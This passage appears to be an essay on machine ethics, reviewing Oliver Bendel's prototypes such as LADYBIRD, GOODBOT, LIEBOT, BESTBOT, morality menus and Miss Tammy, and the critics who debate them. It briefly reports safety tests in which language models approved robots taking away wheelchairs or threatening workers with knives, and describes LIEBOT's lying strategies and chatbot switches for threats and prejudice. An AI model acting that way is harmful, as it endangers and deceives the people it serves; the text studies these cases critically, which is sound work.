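That simpler mower would have a sensor and a stop rule, much like a lift door. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), two ethicists then at Delft, think engineers should deal with harmful machines in general this way. Designers have always added safety features, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, or restricted where people use a machine, keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres, for example. Only machine ethicists, they say, have proposed moral reasoning as the remedy. They want developers to keep artificial moral agents off the market until somebody gives good reasons for building them.

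They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally by itself about more than safety. LADYBIRD doesn't do this, so the ban would not affect it. They would dispute the word "moral", which they think misleads people into believing that a robot cares about them. Their alternative also works for hedgehogs, since owners can stop mowing in the dark if that is when mowers kill the animals.

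Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, develops the idea of restricting the context. He takes the term "envelopment" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says a dishwasher succeeds because engineers built a closed box around a simple machine. A humanoid robot at the sink might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Robbins makes envelopment a condition for acceptable use. People may use a machine whose inner workings they do not understand if they know its training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries, and can keep it where those outputs do no harm. One of his examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that works on one floor of a home, where the user can check for likely problems, whereas a robot that guided blind people outdoors would have no such limits.

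Robbins and Bendel therefore recommend much the same places for opposite reasons. Robbins thinks a bounded setting makes moral reasoning in the machine unnecessary, while Bendel thinks it makes machine morality possible. They disagree less than this suggests, because the "morality" in LADYBIRD consists of a few checks that Robbins would presumably count as part of a well-enveloped machine.

Formosa and Ryan defend artificial moral agents, but their definition also excludes LADYBIRD. They use a scale from the philosopher James Moor. An *implicit* ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An *explicit* ethical agent represents moral principles in its program and applies them to new situations. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicit agents and those higher on the scale. LADYBIRD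 is an implicit agent because its moral reasons are in notes for the developers. Formosa and Ryan even give vacuuming as an example of a task that needs no advanced moral capacities.

In their view, safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when the machine would let harm happen by doing nothing, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with a value such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. Even then, the machine needs moral judgement only if it cannot sensibly leave the decision to a human. LADYBIRD can leave it to a human, because it stops and waits, and the delay does not harm the beetle.

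Their main example is the self-driving car. They reject Robbins's proposal to confine such cars to special zones, because it would leave everyone else to more dangerous human drivers, and because one car could still break down in front of another inside a zone. So they see the strongest case for moral machines in traffic, where Bendel refuses to build them, and little need for the ones he builds for the living room.

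I think the critics are right about how LADYBIRD works, but they are wrong if they conclude that it involves no ethics. A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds and sucks in spiders is as safe for everyone in the house as one that does the reverse, so safety cannot explain the difference. Somebody made a moral choice, or at least a choice about which animals matter. Robbins leaves room for this, since he says that envelopment does not settle which functions people should give a machine. Bendel told Digital Trends, in *Swiss researcher offers blueprints for animal-friendly autonomous machines*, that annotated decision trees make moral assumptions and justifications "explicit". Buyers who read the notes could see which animals the designers had left out, a modest benefit that a plain sensor does not offer.

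### What the owner owes the animals

Bendel's own reasons for building these machines raise a further problem for the argument about private morality. He told Digital Trends that robots frighten, disturb and injure animals, that designers think mainly of people, and that this "must change". If animals matter in that way, they are among the others whom the owner might harm, and the owner's preferences cannot settle what the robot may do to them. If they do not matter, the owner's preferences can settle it, but then sparing the ladybird is more like choosing the machine's colour.

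Coghlan and Parker start from animals' interests and set out a framework of the ways AI could damage those interests. On that approach, a mower that kills a hedgehog wrongs or at least harms the hedgehog, whatever the mower's owner thinks about hedgehogs. Unlike the owner, the hedgehog has not consented to the risk.

Bendel could keep most of his argument by accepting a minimum standard, as with coffee, but he would have to decide where to set it. Hedgehogs are mammals, and there is little doubt that they feel pain. It is much less certain that ladybirds feel anything. It therefore seems reasonable to require every manufacturer to protect hedgehogs but leave the treatment of beetles to the owner. The appeal to private morality would then suit the vacuum cleaner much better than the mower, which needs a rule that binds even people who do not care about hedgehogs.

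### A household robot with many tasks

Both designs also depend on the machine having only one job. In *The Universal Robot of the 21st Century* (2025), Bendel writes that a robot for all kinds of tasks will probably reach the mass market in the foreseeable future, with large language models handling much of its communication, perception and control. His website post *The Rise of General-purpose Robots* describes this robot's predecessors, such as Digit, Apollo and Figure 03, as already widespread.

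Some robots are meant for the home. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) describes Neo, a 20,000-dollar humanoid from the company 1X that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher. For tricky tasks, an employee wearing a virtual reality headset takes over and can see whatever the robot sees in the house. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) writes that researchers used to think language models were too slow and too weak in spatial and physical understanding to control a robot fully, but that these limits are "starting to melt away".

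Such a robot would still work in a bounded place, but its task would no longer be simple. If it did fifty chores and each needed fifteen checks, the middle of Bendel's workable range, the designers would have to justify 750 checks, and 1,225 pairs of chores might conflict. They could have the robot follow LADYBIRD's decision tree whenever it vacuums. That would still protect the beetles, but the tree doesn't cover whether to stop vacuuming when somebody falls in the next room. A vacuum cleaner can do nothing about the fall, but a humanoid might, so the first of Formosa and Ryan's cases now applies at home. The third also applies if the robot hands out medicine.

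The stakes are also higher because the robot can do more. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports safety tests in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several models also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife. LADYBIRD could do neither, however badly its software failed. Much of its safety came from how little it could do, and only some from working in a living room.

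This consequence follows from Bendel's distinction between simple and complex moral machines, but he does not state it in his summary of the 2025 paper or his posts about that paper. The summary mentions individual, social and ecological problems in general terms. According to *A New Paper on Universal Robots*, he suggested in an individual discussion that universal robots be built like apes or early humans, which can move on all fours and stand up when necessary. That would solve some of the safety problems of two-legged robots, but it does not address which commands the robots should refuse.

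## Chatbots and care robots

Three of the prototypes that Bendel's teams built between 2013 and 2018 were chatbots. He chose chatbots for practical reasons, not because a chat window is a closed setting. In his chapter *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik*, written in 2018, he explains that his business informatics students already knew the programming languages, that chatbots are easy to connect to other systems, and that people express much of their morality in language. His second and third chatbots were connected to other systems, which made both harder to predict than the first.

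### GOODBOT, alone on one computer

In 2012 one of Bendel's students typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into several chatbots. Some replied that the topic did not interest them, and others returned to the subject they were built for. Bendel imagined a young person in crisis reading such answers. In 2013 he published seven "meta-rules" for a better chatbot, and three students then built GOODBOT.

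Bendel lists GOODBOT's rules in *The GOODBOT Project*, which heise published in 2016. GOODBOT must make clear that it is a machine, take the user's problems seriously, not hurt the user, not lie without making that clear, not moralise, not spy, and bring the user back to reality after some time. Bendel saw that these rules can conflict, since the truth sometimes hurts. The students therefore ranked two of them, so that GOODBOT does not lie "unless this would breach rule 3", the rule against hurting the user. In a note to *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), Bendel gives the example of a user who asks whether he or she is ugly. GOODBOT should never say yes, and it also had no camera to judge the user's appearance.

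GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence. It then compares what the user types with a list of words and sentences, such as "suicide" and "I have lost my job", and adds up points. In an invented example, losing a job counts 2 points, a mention of suicide counts 5, and the three levels of alarm start at 2, 5 and 8 points. A user who mentions both has 7 points and reaches the second level. On the first two levels, GOODBOT asks questions and tries to console the user. On the third, it gives out an emergency number.

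Designers can read the whole list and know what will trigger an alarm, but it contains only what they thought of. "I won't be around at Christmas" may score nothing, while "my boss is killing me" may score several points. Bendel warned that errors could have serious consequences. He also conceded that GOODBOT's own words might give someone harmful ideas, and that one could well ban chatbots for that reason.

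Bendel (2018), in the Swiss magazine *Netzwoche*, calls GOODBOT a "closed system" with a knowledge base that his team built. It ran on one computer without internet access, which made it easy to control but nearly useless in practice. GOODBOT was supposed to choose the right emergency number using the user's IP address, which usually reveals the country, but this function was of little use without a connection. Of all Bendel's chatbots, GOODBOT best fits the idea of a closed, manageable environment, and he was dissatisfied with it because it was closed.

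### LIEBOT and the open web

For the next chatbot, Bendel reversed the rule against lying. He wanted to show that a machine can spread untruths systematically, and to learn from it how to build trustworthy machines. Kevin Schwegler, then a student, programmed LIEBOT in 2016 and connected it to search engines, another chatbot and WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words. When a user asked a question, LIEBOT looked for an answer that was probably true, then altered it using one of seven strategies.

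One of LIEBOT's strategies is negation, which turns "Bern is the capital of Switzerland" into "Bern is not the capital of Switzerland". Another is substitution, which replaces a term with one from a connected service, sometimes in several steps. In the summer of 2016, LIEBOT used information from Yahoo to produce the statement that Donald Trump was President of the United States. Substitution is less reliable than negation because the new sentence may also be true, as when Cologne replaces Basel in "Basel lies on the Rhine". Both strategies need to start with a true sentence, because the negation of a false one is true.

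When a German newspaper asked who Angela Merkel was, LIEBOT answered that she was Chancellor and the best rapper in the world. Bendel's team could not explain the answer offhand. He writes in the chapter that LIEBOT was "weitgehend unkalkulierbar" (largely unpredictable) except on energy drinks and tourism in Basel, where it could draw on its own small knowledge base. LIEBOT had simple rules and did not learn, but simple rules are not enough to make a machine predictable if they work on material from the web. This is a problem for the design method behind LADYBIRD, which relies on simple checks to keep a machine predictable.

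Bendel kept LIEBOT contained by giving access only to about 50 people who had asked for it by email. The avatar also signalled some lies by growing a long nose or blushing. The project eventually ended because some of the outside web services it relied on disappeared and there was no budget for repairs.

### BESTBOT and the camera

BESTBOT (2018) combined GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's connections. Bendel wrote in *Netzwoche* that this openness also made the chatbot less predictable, a problem his team would have to address. In the chapter he suggested more meta-rules or lists of forbidden content. He also wanted BESTBOT to notice problems that users do not put into words. Bendel's talk slides (2017) mention face recognition and analysis of how the user types.

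The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* describes BESTBOT, a chatbot that compares what users type with their facial expressions. If somebody types "I'm fine" but looks sad, it asks about the difference, though it gives the typed statement more weight than the camera image. If the conversation gets worse, it escalates through several levels, up to an emergency number. The team wrote twelve rules for BESTBOT but had not implemented two of them. One of those two would have made it tell users when its sources disagree, a rule that a chatbot connected to the web needs.

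The camera created different problems. Bendel points out that strangers may get access to the data, that faulty sensors can produce false conclusions, and that a record of someone's emotions can grow into a personality profile. People usually chat at home, at school or in the office, where they expect some privacy, and the analysis takes place "ausgerechnet" (of all places) there. A private room makes things harder for BESTBOT because people have more to hide there, although it makes things easier for LADYBIRD because few people's views count.

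BESTBOT asks for consent and lets users delete their data. Bendel told The Decoder that large companies were very unlikely to give their customers this freedom. Bendel, Studer and Richards (2019) call BESTBOT a moral machine "with some immoral implications", which come from the camera the team added to make it better at helping.

### The morality menu

The developers chose the rules for all three chatbots. In 2018 Bendel proposed letting users make some of these decisions. A morality menu displays a list of rules, each with a slider that turns it on or off, and the machine then behaves as its owner would. The menu puts the argument from the owner's own morality into practice. Bendel told ti&m that some of his colleagues want machines to meet higher moral standards than people do, whereas he wants to transfer individual beliefs to them.

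According to *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022), a collection of posts on Bendel's website, three students built a menu for the chatbot MOBO between June 2019 and January 2020. The user enters some personal information and sets nine rules, which determine, for example, whether MOBO gives compliments, shows prejudice in its answers or threatens the other person. Because each rule is either on or off, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so even a short menu is hard to test completely.

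Bendel (2020), in *The Morality Menu Project*, discusses the menu's advantages and disadvantages and recommends it only for "certain moral machines". His group tried to solve one difficulty, the lack of a standard. For a project that Bendel had started, Simon Giller developed a "morality markup language" for writing moral rules in a form that different machines can read. Giller thought the biggest problem was that moral concepts vary. Two people may both switch on "honest", for example, but disagree about whether a polite compliment is a lie.

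The switches for prejudice and threats show a more basic weakness of the menu, which passes on its user's morality, even a bad one, unless the developers leave some options out. A chatbot that threatens people on request can be useful in a laboratory, but a product would need a minimum standard that users cannot switch off, just as a robot mower needs a rule about hedgehogs.

Bendel also designed a menu for a voice assistant like Google Duplex, which makes phone calls for its owner. One slider determined whether the assistant would sound like a human or a machine. The owner sets it, but the assistant may deceive the restaurant employee who answers the phone, so the owner's morality is not enough even for booking a table. When Duplex imitated human pauses and "ums", people protested, and Google made it identify itself as software. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri*, a recent post on Bendel's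 website, connects the idea to Apple's assistant.

### Lio in the care home

In 2022 Marc Heimann, a student of Bendel's, developed a menu for Lio, a care robot from the Swiss company F&P Robotics. The prototype, CARE-MOMO, groups its sliders into three categories, and the care recipient uses them to set how the robot treats him or her. In one respect a menu suits Lio better than it suits the vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD, because the person Lio affects most can choose its settings, while ladybirds cannot choose LADYBIRD's.

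*The CARE-MOMO in Florence* claims that the menu supports the patient's autonomy and "ensures his or her well-being". The post gives no results from patients to support this, and tests in care facilities were still to come.

A care robot's mistakes can have serious consequences, even in a care home, which may look like a manageable environment because the corridors are familiar, mealtimes are regular and the residents are the same every day. A resident may need help with medicine or with getting out of bed, and may be unable to leave the room when the robot makes a mistake. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation*, expects that autonomous systems will face moral problems particularly in the care of old people. In the 2018 chapter, Bendel wrote that care robots might strengthen people's personal autonomy but weaken their control over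 information about themselves, and that there is a danger that the robots become spies.

A hypothetical switch on the menu could be labelled "Do not tell anyone if I refuse my tablets". The resident wants privacy, but the nurse needs to know because a missed dose may be dangerous, and the resident's daughter wants a phone call. If the resident has dementia, she may later no longer understand the choice she made. The menu can store her preference, but somebody still has to decide whether it should override the nurse's duty.

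Other residents complicate things further. If 30 people share a robot, it has to determine whose settings apply. The obvious method is face recognition, which raises the same privacy problem as BESTBOT. In a shared room, one resident may want the robot to chat while the other wants silence.

A home could reduce these conflicts by limiting the menu to harmless personal matters, such as how the robot addresses the resident, and setting shared rules for medicine and emergencies. The menu would cover less, but it would still include the decisions that belong to the resident.

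The choice matters most when no carer is present. *Machine ethics in care* examines whether care robots should be "moral avatars" that act on their users' values. The argument it examines assumes that the robots need no permanent supervision, because otherwise they could hardly make up for a shortage of carers. But an unsupervised robot may follow a bad setting for hours before anyone notices.

### Miss Tammy, guided by prompts

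Petakovic (2019) pointed out in *The Enhancing Moral Machine E-MOMA*, a thesis at Bendel's university, that the moral code of a rule-based chatbot stays the same until somebody edits it by hand. With language models, developers can guide a chatbot in ordinary sentences, which Bendel calls "moral prompt engineering". Rellstab and Bendel (2025) describe one such chatbot in *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering*. They developed Miss Tammy between February 2024 and February 2025 as a customised version of ChatGPT that coaches pupils aged 14 to 16 through conflicts online.

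Myriam Rellstab, who built Miss Tammy for her bachelor thesis, gave it three kinds of guidance.

- She wrote 50 instructions, such as "Encourage respectful communication in all online environments".
- She added sample questions and dialogues. In one dialogue, a pupil proposes a hate page about a teacher, and a classmate suggests talking to him or the school management instead.
- She uploaded or linked to netiquettes, the rules of online conduct that Swiss schools publish on their websites. Miss Tammy can look up passages in them while it answers.

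When a user typed a phrase on GOODBOT's list, the program added a fixed number of points, and its developers could trace every step. Miss Tammy's instructions are instead text that the language model processes together with the pupil's message. They make some answers more likely and others less likely, but an instruction does not itself block an answer that violates it. Miss Tammy can respond sensibly to a quarrel that nobody foresaw, though Rellstab and Bendel acknowledge that its answers can vary from one dialogue to the next.

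How well a prompt works also depends on its design. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared 11 ways of prompting across four families of language models, testing moral judgement and resistance to manipulation. Compact prompts with examples did better than prompts for complex, multi-stage reasoning, which proved fragile when the researchers altered the questions. This supports Rellstab's use of sample dialogues, though a prompt with 50 instructions is not compact.

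Twenty pupils from two classes at a Swiss school took part in the external test. The team divided them into two groups, one for each model.

| Measure | Miss Tammy | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and appropriateness, from 0 to 6 | 5.38 | 4.47 |
| Clearly worded answers | 98.33% | 88.33% |
| Average length of an answer | 232 words | 240 words |

The difference in politeness is fairly large, but the sample is small and the paper gives no measure of how much the ratings varied. The clarity percentages are consistent with 59 and 53 clear answers out of 60. If the two models were equally clear, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and more often if one pupil judged several answers. Rellstab and Bendel conclude that Miss Tammy can contain looming conflicts, but the published figures measure politeness and clarity, and a polite answer doesn't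 always calm a quarrel.

The paper on Miss Tammy also raises a moral objection to the chatbot. Pupils cannot choose or assess the standards it applies, which might undermine their autonomy. A human coach also brings standards but can change their mind about them.

Rellstab did not fully control the setting either. OpenAI's editing tool automatically changed her instructions when somebody reopened it, and in early 2025 the uploaded documents disappeared from many customised chatbots for unknown reasons, so Miss Tammy had to be rebuilt. According to *Abstracts*, Bendel had written that blind people who use an app that describes images similarly depend on the "world view and morality" of the provider, which can deny them certain descriptions.

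### Is a chat window a manageable place?

A chat window limits how people communicate with a chatbot, but not what they say. In *Zur sprachlichen Interaktion mit Chatbots*, the linguist Netaya Lotze analysed conversations with four chatbots from the years 2000 to 2006. Users insulted them, up to six times in a single dialogue, and tested them with irony, allusions and foreign languages. About a fifth of the chatbots' replies did not properly fit what the user had written. All four systems had the same narrow window, but only Max did better, because its designers had also narrowed the conversation by leading users through prepared scripts. Today's language models give ill-fitting replies far less often, but their users are probably no easier to predict.

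The stakes vary just as widely, from a user who wants a recipe to one who is thinking about suicide. *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, a recent post on Bendel's website, says that he was already discussing in 2013 whether a chatbot should be able to alert the police automatically. The post calls this risky and, with millions of users, perhaps impractical. It says that offering support and giving an emergency number "still seem to be effective", but this is an impression, because the post does not report what happened to users in distress after they received such a number.

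A simple calculation supports the caution about the police. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and one in a thousand is in acute danger. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 90,000 people who are in danger and 999,000 who are not. If the chatbot only shows a phone number, false alarms are a small nuisance, like LADYBIRD's needless stops. If it calls the police, officers will visit about eleven people who are safe for every one who needs help. Conversation is equally open in both cases, but the chatbot that only shows a number is much easier to justify because it can do less.

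Bendel noted in 2018 that chatbots can act as well as talk, and mentioned Anna, IKEA's chatbot, which opened the restaurant's web page when a customer was hungry. He added that chatbots do not move or directly influence anything in the physical world unless somebody builds them into robots or other suitable machines. That limit now offers less protection because current assistants can use other programs as tools. The table compares his chatbots with such an assistant.

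| System | Outside information | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOODBOT | None | Typed text | Reply, give a number |
| LIEBOT | Search engines, WordNet, another chatbot | Typed text | Reply with a falsehood |
| BESTBOT | Web sources | Typed text and the user's face | Reply, give a number |
| Miss Tammy | School netiquettes, besides what GPT-4o learned in training | What the pupil writes | Reply, advise |
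| Assistant with tools | Websites, files, messages | Anything the user gives it access to | Send emails, change files, run programs |

An assistant that can send emails affects people other than its user, so the user's consent and morality are not enough to determine what it may do. Even a test environment may be less closed than its designers think. If a configuration error connected the environment to the internet, an assistant told that everything was a simulation could change files on real systems.
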